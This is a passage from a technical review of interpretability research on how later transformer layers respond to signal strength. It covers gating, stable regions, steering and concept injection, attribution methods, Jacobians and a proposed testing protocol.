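Here $z$ is the normalised stream at the current position, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the average gate value was 0.12, so the gates removed most of the heads' output. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The gated model also predicted text slightly better.

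The gate has to depend on the context to have the full effect. With gates that were the same for every input, the first token still received 36.4 percent of attention. Qiu and colleagues also tried gating the values a head reads from other tokens, where the gate can't depend on the token that is attending to them. This reduced the largest activation to 125, but the first token still received 29.7 percent of attention, which is further evidence that sinks don't require massive activations.

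This kind of gate selects by context, which it reads from the stream at the current position. It doesn't measure how strong the head's output is, so it can block a strong signal and let a weak one through.

### Small changes and sudden jumps

Massive activations vary too little from text to text to show how later layers respond to different strengths, so researchers vary the strength themselves. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts and recorded the stream after the first layer at the last token. They then moved gradually from one prompt's vector, $A$, to the other's, $B$, by inserting

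$$A + \alpha\,(B - A)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and measured how far the final stream moved.

In Qwen2 0.5B, one pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". As $\alpha$ increased, the output barely changed at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then barely changed again. The researchers call the flat stretches stable regions, while others call them activation plateaus. When the prompts meant nearly the same thing, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$.

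Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, and it was nearly absent in models with random weights. Models therefore learn the plateaus. Normalisation alone can't produce them, because the direction of the mixture turns steadily as $\alpha$ rises. This experiment tests competition between two signals and doesn't isolate the strength of one. The same is true of the experiment with mixed country names in Claude, which showed a similar threshold.

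A flat curve also doesn't prove that later layers removed the change. Because the stream grows with depth, a small change barely shows in the final stream even if later layers preserve it. Later layers might preserve small changes and amplify large ones, and the result would look much the same on this measure.

### Why the threshold depends on direction

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, varied the direction of the change as well as its size. They rotated the stream towards a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, which rules out an effect of overall size. Most tests used layer 2 of Gemma 2 9B and measured the change in the second-to-last layer, and the main result held in five other models. (Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception to their own results, but didn't say which version they tested.)

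To find a direction for gender, for example, the researchers averaged the difference between the streams over pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". Small rotations had little effect in any direction, but rotations towards such concept directions usually changed the output more than equal rotations towards random ones. When the researchers measured the effect on next-token probabilities, the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least.

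They also tested whether the model is more sensitive to a single concept than to a mixture of two. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of two directions in a mixture that just reaches the threshold, and let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. They fitted

$$\left(\frac{r_1}{R_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{r_2}{R_2}\right)^p = 1$$

If $p = 2$, mixtures are as effective as single concepts once each direction is measured relative to its own threshold. A higher $p$ means mixtures have to be stronger to be as effective. The average $p$ was 2.42 for concept directions and between 2.03 and 2.05 for three sets of control directions.

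The effect is real but small. If the model is equally sensitive to two concepts, a $p$ of 2.42 means that an equal mixture has to be only about 6 percent longer than either concept alone to reach the threshold, compared with 41 percent if each concept had an independent threshold. The true effect may be larger, because the directions probably don't match the model's own features exactly. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was 3 to 3.4 along the true directions but only 2.3 to 2.6 along directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

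Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim interpret this as error correction. Features probably overlap in the stream, so each active feature adds a little noise along many others, and later layers should filter out the noise without erasing real features. They acknowledge other explanations. For example, the layers might pull unusual vectors back towards the kinds that real text produces, without treating particular directions as features.

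On either explanation, later layers respond least to small changes and let large ones dominate. We would expect the opposite if they resisted strong signals most. The weak response to small changes might also help explain why Templeton and colleagues had to steer so strongly, since an added vector may have no visible effect until it moves the activation off the plateau.

### What normalisation does to a very large vector

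Normalisation also limits an added vector's effect. Once the vector makes up most of the stream, lengthening it further hardly matters. As the vector grows, everything else in the next sublayer's input shrinks. If an experimenter adds a vector at right angles to a stream of length 100, the original content keeps 71 percent of its usual length in that input when the added vector has length 100, 24 percent at length 400 and 10 percent at length 1,000. At high strengths, later layers receive little besides the added vector, regardless of the text.

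Later layers are also less able to remove a stronger signal. Normalisation gives a sublayer's input about the same length however large the stream becomes, so the sublayer's output has a maximum length. If each layer can write a vector of length 30 at most, it can cancel an added signal of length 30 but remove only 3 percent of one of length 1,000. Massive activations last through the middle layers for a similar reason, and they disappear only where an MLP has weights large enough to write values in the thousands. A very strong signal can therefore survive even if later layers write against it whatever its strength.

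### Detecting an injected concept

Steering experiments test these limits on behaviour. Lindsey introduced one kind, the planted-thought test, which Gurnee and colleagues used to study relay heads. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the planted concept in about 20 percent of trials, with almost no false alarms.

Detection doesn't keep improving as the injection gets stronger. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked most often, though the best strength varied between concepts. At high strengths, the model became consumed by the concept instead of reporting it. Normalisation could explain this if the added vector crowds out information about the question, but unnatural activations could also produce similar behaviour by making the model incoherent.

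Open models show the same tension between detection and coherence. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested Qwen and Llama models with 821 concepts. For Qwen, it covered 15 injection layers and five strengths from 3.5 to 6. Answers became less coherent in both models as the strength increased, but Qwen began to detect injections at lower strengths and tolerated them better. We can't compare these strengths directly with the 2 and 4 used for Claude, because each number multiplies a vector whose length depends on the model and the concept.

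Whether a model reports an injection also depends heavily on the prompt. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model normally denied noticing anything, but the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream, though these weakened in the final layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, sensitivity to the injection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

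Context seems to control how much of the signal the late layers let through. They weaken a signal that was evident in earlier layers, but with a different prompt, far more of it affects the answer. However, the logit lens may be inaccurate for middle layers. The prompt might also strengthen the detection signal before it reaches the last layers, so the rise in sensitivity alone doesn't show which layers caused it.

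The model also seems to detect an injected concept more easily than it identifies it. Its answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected, and the document raised this to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would take about 3.2 bits. The response therefore depends partly on the concept, but much of it could be a general reaction to an unusual residual stream.

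### Recovering from steering

Models occasionally overcome steering while it is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues steered models towards topics unrelated to the user's question. In 3.8 percent of trials, Llama 3.3 70B stopped in the middle of an answer, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question. Smaller models did this in less than 1 percent of trials. Prompts that encouraged Llama to monitor itself raised its rate about fourfold.

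McKenzie and colleagues found 26 sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.3 70B that were 4.4 times as active during off-topic text as in ordinary answers. Ablating all of them reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25 percent, while ablating random features with similar activity had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the features help trigger the model's recovery from off-topic text, but most recoveries still happened without them.

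This self-correction is weaker evidence that later layers cancel the steering vector. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues found that the moment of correction depends largely on the text already written. The off-topic words could therefore trigger the correction when they return to the model as input, without later layers opposing the steering vector within a single pass. Something more may happen after the correction, since under the same steering, text that followed a natural correction improved on the baseline 2.1 times as much as text that followed an on-topic opening of equal length.

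### How the shapes fit together

These experiments found several shapes of response, and none of them depends on size alone.

| Shape | Example | What matters besides size |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | The next layer's opposition; swaps of core neurons | Direction, which sets the sign and size of the gain |
| Quadratic | The MLPs that create massive activations | Direction; an equally large value elsewhere has no such effect |
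| Threshold | Stable regions | Direction, and whether the two inputs differ in meaning |
| Saturating | Very large added vectors | Size relative to the rest of the stream, which the context changes |
| Rising, then falling | Detection of injected concepts | The concept, the layer and the prompt |

The proportional and threshold results can both hold because they cover different distances. Patrawala and colleagues measured how one layer responds to the layer before it, whereas stable regions involve nearly the whole network. Suppose each layer makes the change from one outcome to the other 10 percent steeper. The response in any one layer would look almost straight, but after 25 layers the change would be about 11 times as steep. Consistent with this, Janiak and colleagues found smoother curves in Qwen2 1.5B when they inserted the mixture after layer 7 instead of layer 1, which leaves fewer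 layers to sharpen the change.

The size of the change matters too. Jaca and colleagues found that the effect of a small disturbance can stay exactly proportional to its size as it passes through the middle layers. This can be true even if a change ten times as large would push the model into another stable region. A constant gain near the model's normal state therefore doesn't rule out a threshold further away. A threshold for the whole network also doesn't mean that any single layer has one.

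## How to test whether a later layer gates an earlier signal

The common measurements can all give a wrong impression of whether a later layer gates an earlier signal, each for a different reason.

### Cosine similarity ignores length

Suppose an earlier layer writes a signal $s$ of length 1. The next layer erases it completely and also writes new information of length 3 at right angles to it. The next layer's contribution is then $-s + 3n$, where $n$ also has length 1, and its cosine with the signal is

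$$\frac{-1}{\sqrt{1^2 + 3^2}} \approx -0.32$$

This looks like weak opposition, but the layer has removed the entire signal. A layer that writes $-0.1s + 0.3n$ has the same cosine but removes only a tenth of the signal. An average cosine of about −0.2 is therefore compatible with the eigenvalues near −1 that Patrawala and colleagues found in their single-layer Jacobian test.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, propose a measure that takes length into account. Their projection ratio is the fraction of a vector $b$ that another vector $a$ contains:

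$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

If $b$ is the signal and $a$ is the next layer's contribution, the ratio is −1 when the layer erases the whole signal and −0.1 when it erases a tenth. If $a$ is the whole residual stream, the ratio measures how much of the signal is present, but not where it came from. For example, if one head erases "France" and another writes it again from a different source, the ratio returns to 1.

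### Direct logit attribution gives credit for erased signals

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into one term per component. The direct effects in the Hydra study are an example. The method assumes that each component's output reaches the end of the model intact, so if a later component erases that output, the earlier component still gets full credit.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues found a clear case of suppression in GELU-4L, a small research model with four layers of eight heads each. They tracked every component's output through the model on 300 samples of its training data. The output of one first-layer head, L0H2, stayed almost intact through the first two layers. In the third layer, six heads together removed a median of 90.7 percent of it by writing in the opposite direction.

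To check that these six heads were responding to L0H2, the researchers also subtracted L0H2's output from what the heads copy, without changing where they attend. With this change, 91 percent of L0H2's output remained in the residual stream after the third layer's attention, compared with 12 percent in a normal run.

Direct logit attribution is misleading for both L0H2 and the erasing heads. In a comparison of the logits of the model's two leading tokens, the erasing heads tended to favour the opposite token from the one L0H2 seemed to favour, and on average they cancelled about 61 percent of L0H2's apparent contribution.

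To test whether L0H2 really contributed to a prediction, the researchers wrote four prompts that should make it look important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", GELU-4L ranks "bottom" ahead of "top", and the attribution method attributes some of that lead to L0H2. The amount attributed to L0H2 stayed about the same when the researchers replaced its input with unrelated text, but the same replacement greatly changed the amounts for the four other heads that had seemed most important. L0H2 therefore pushes towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and later heads remove most of that push.

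The erasing heads appear to lower the logit of "bottom", so a researcher could easily mistake them for copy suppressors, when they are only clearing away a vector that has little to do with the prediction. Some of the late opposition in the Hydra study could be this kind of clearing. Changing the earlier component's input, as with L0H2, would help distinguish the two, because copy suppression should stop once the model no longer predicts the word, while clearing should continue.

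The study covers a single head in one small model, GELU-4L. It also tests only the presence or absence of L0H2's output, which leaves open whether the erasing heads respond in proportion to that output or only above some threshold.

### Ablation can create the response it finds

Suppose a signal's strength varies between 8 and 12 in ordinary text. A later neuron writes nothing along the signal's direction when the strength is above 5, and adds enough to bring it up to 5 when it is below. This neuron never affects the signal in ordinary text. But if an experimenter deletes the signal, the neuron writes 5 and looks like a backup that the signal had been suppressing.

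Patrawala and colleagues give a similar warning about the most extreme settings of their scaling experiment, which put the model in states that don't occur during training or normal use.

The dose experiments reduce this problem by moving a neuron's activation between the values it takes on two matched statements. Each value occurs naturally, but its combination with the rest of the residual stream may not.

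### Transcoders can represent conditional suppression

A transcoder replaces an MLP with a wider network in which only a few features are active at a time. Each feature has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, show that the direct effect of feature $i$ on a later feature $j$ at the same token is

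$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $z_i$ is how active feature $i$ is, $d_i$ is the direction it writes and $e_j$ is the direction that feature $j$ reads. The part in brackets is the same on every input. If it is negative, feature $i$ suppresses feature $j$, and more so when feature $i$ is more active.

Suppression can still depend on context, because a feature is active only if its total input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature suppresses "France" when active, and its activity is the "France" signal plus the signal for an instruction to avoid France, minus 12, or zero if the result is negative. With a "France" signal of 10 and no instruction, the feature is inactive. If the instruction adds 5, the feature's activity is 3 and it suppresses "France". A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer's output could show how strong "France" is there, but it couldn't represent this rule.

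Transcoder features are also about as easy to understand as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

### What attribution graphs leave out

The attribution graphs described earlier link such features across all layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method and tests it on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. For example, when the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball raise the logit of "basketball" and lower that of "football".

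To make these effects add up exactly, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors at their values for that prompt. They also add an error term for whatever the features miss. Error terms affect later features, but the graph can't show what causes them. In one disguised request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

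Successful suppression is also hard to see in a graph, because a completely suppressed feature is inactive and the graphs include only active features by default. The researchers found the suppressed "can't answer" features in Haiku by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. This method works when researchers already suspect what the model is suppressing, but is less useful for finding suppression they don't expect.

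Studying the fixed links between features, instead of a single prompt, doesn't fully solve this. Many of those links connect features that are never active together, so they have no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues filter them out by giving more weight to features that are often active together. But a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it, so the filter also tends to remove the links that matter most for suppression.

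The graphs also hold attention patterns fixed, so they don't show why a head attends where it does. Newer methods address this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention patterns through pairs of features and add this information to the graphs. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, look for the signals that cause a head's attention, using one forward pass and no replacement model. Either method could in principle reveal copy suppression.

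### A choice of tool that hides amplification

Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of all later layers. This simplifies the graphs, but it can hide how later layers amplify a signal.

For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. These features also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The graph built from cross-layer transcoders replaces the whole chain with features in layer 1. Someone who used only that graph would conclude that an early layer writes "Copenhagen" once and later layers simply read it.

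The chain is good evidence of amplification only if the original model does the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well their graphs predict the effects of ablating features in the original model and found a rank correlation of 0.72 over 20 prompts. But the test used absolute values, so it can't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish amplification from suppression.

They also disturbed the original model and the replacement model in the same way. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew much larger over further layers. The changes diverged even more in size than in direction. The researchers suspect this is because the replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed. Attribution graphs are therefore better for suggesting which nearby features interact than for measuring how much a signal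 grows over many layers.

### Jacobians across the whole model

Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the effect of a small early change on the final residual stream. Fernando and Guitchounts did this for the same Llama, OLMo and Gemma models as before. For a model whose last layer is $L$, the product from layer $\ell$ onwards is

$$P_\ell = J_L \cdots J_{\ell+1} J_\ell$$

with each layer's pass-through term included. They then measured how evenly $P_\ell$ stretches different directions. If $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which it stretches direction $i$, the effective rank is

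$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

This is 10 if the product stretches ten directions equally and flattens all the others.

In Llama, the effective rank was about 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for the whole model, out of 4,096 directions. In Gemma, it fell to 5.9 for the whole model. In OLMo, the whole model's effective rank was about 326 before training and 42 afterwards, so training produces most of the concentration. Later layers evidently respond much more to a few directions in the early residual stream than to the rest.

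A low effective rank doesn't mean that most directions disappear. Suppose a model stretches one direction 300-fold and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. Its effective rank is only 1.7, though it has suppressed nothing. Effective rank measures how unequal the amplification is. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven directions in Llama survive to the end, but testing that requires separately measuring whether the remaining directions shrink.

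The eigenvalues of individual layers partly show how much those layers shrink signals. In layers 5 to 19 of Llama, only 17 to 30 percent of the eigenvalues were larger than 1 in absolute value. But eigenvalues can't explain most of the concentration. When the researchers removed the non-normal part of each Jacobian and kept the eigenvalues the same, the effective rank for Llama as a whole rose from 7.1 to 45.4.

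They also asked whether layers favour particular coordinates of the residual stream. In trained models, layers with nearly symmetric Jacobians tended to amplify coordinates whose activity is linked to several different groups of other coordinates. In Gemma, strongly non-normal layers tended to shrink such coordinates. Untrained OLMo had no such pattern. The effects were moderate. Because a single coordinate usually has no clear meaning, these results don't identify which signals the layers favour.

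The researchers took the stream at the last token of each text and passed it through each layer with no other tokens to attend to, so the results can't show whether the surrounding words change what a layer does with a signal. Including those words would make the Jacobian much larger. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 4.1 million stream values per layer in Llama, so a full Jacobian for one layer would have about 17 trillion entries. Jaca and colleagues also found the full Jacobian too demanding on memory and analysed one part of a layer at a time.

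*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) covers more of the context by measuring how a change in the middle of the model affects the final layer one token ahead. It uses four models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and 96 prompts, ranging from Swahili encyclopedia articles to Python code. The factors by which later layers stretch changes in different directions approximately follow power laws. If the factors fall off this gradually, no natural cutoff separates the directions that later layers amplify from those they don't.

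All of these results concern very small changes, so they can miss a threshold like the one in the neuron described earlier, which subtracts only the part of a signal above 8. To find such a threshold, researchers have to vary the signal's strength.

### A protocol for testing one component

Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make falsifiable and reproducible claims. For gating, this means predicting how a component will respond as a signal changes. None of the experiments described so far combines all of the following steps, although the dose experiments include several.

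1. Choose a direction with a proven causal effect. Patch the signal between matched prompts and check that the answer changes as expected, using different prompts from the ones used to find the direction. J-lens vectors need extra care here, because the method selects directions with large downstream effects.

2. Vary the signal's strength within its natural range. First record how strong it is in several thousand ordinary texts. Then keep the prompt the same and change the strength from $s$ to $s'$ by adding $(s'-s)\,d$ to the stream, where $d$ is the direction with length 1. If the strength usually lies between 4 and 12, test several values in that range. Repeat the test with the stream's total length held constant, so that a change in length can't explain the result.

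3. Record the component's response on all three measures of strength. For size, measure how much the component writes along $d$. For share, divide the signal by the stream's norm before and after the component. For effect, measure the change in the logits. Also record what the component writes in other directions, since it might respond to "France" by writing "Paris".

4. Compare the signal with random directions and with other meaningful directions of equal strength. Random directions show how the component treats almost anything it receives. Other meaningful directions show whether this signal gets special treatment. Match them first by size and then by effect on the output, because two signals can be equal on one measure and very different on the other. To test whether context matters, repeat the comparison with the same strengths in a different kind of text.

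5. Predict the response at strengths that you haven't used yet. Fit both a straight line and a line with a bend to some of the measurements, then see which better predicts the rest. Include strengths near both ends of the natural range. As *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* points out, the architecture doesn't guarantee a simple response, so the data have to justify any straight line. Analyse individual prompts too, since averaging can hide thresholds.

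6. Freeze attention and normalisation in turn. Hold the attention weights at their values from the undisturbed run, then release them and hold the normalisation divisors instead. If the response disappears when attention is frozen, the signal works by changing where heads attend, as in copy suppression. If it remains, the signal works through what heads copy, as in GELU-4L, or through MLPs. If a response that had levelled off becomes straight when normalisation is frozen, normalisation caused the levelling-off.

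7. Disable the supposed gate and check whether the signal changes as predicted. Hold the component's output at its value for a middling strength, so that it still makes its usual contribution but no longer responds. If it normally reduces an increase of 4 to an increase of 3, the full 4 should now come through. Measure the signal immediately after the component and again at the output, where self-repair may have hidden part of the difference. Choose the layer beforehand. In their perturbation experiments, Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect, which helps to find a mechanism but can exaggerate its importance.

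8. Repeat the test on other model families, including models with different kinds of MLP, because a result from one family may not hold in another, as with adjacent-layer opposition. Report the models in which the prediction fails as well.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for signals of strength 4, 8 and 12. The percentages and the threshold are only examples. Dilution also scales every signal's share of the stream equally, but it has a separate row because the signals keep their size. The last column gives the gap between signals of strength 8 and 12 after the component, first in a normal run and then with the component disabled as in step 7.

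| Hypothesis | Written along the signal at 4, 8 and 12 | Written along other directions at the same strengths | Difference between 8 and 12 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform scaling (everything shrinks by 10%) | −0.4, −0.8, −1.2 | The same | 3.6, then 4 |
| Direction-specific gain (this signal grows by 25%) | +1, +2, +3 | Different amounts, often near 0 | 5, then 4 |
| Proportional opposition (removes 25%) | −1, −2, −3 | Near 0 if it targets this signal; the same if it damps everything | 3, then 4 |
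| Threshold gating (removes whatever exceeds 8) | 0, 0, −4 | 0, or a bend at a different strength | 0, then 4 |
| Dilution (the stream grows around the signal) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 4 both times, but a smaller share of the stream |
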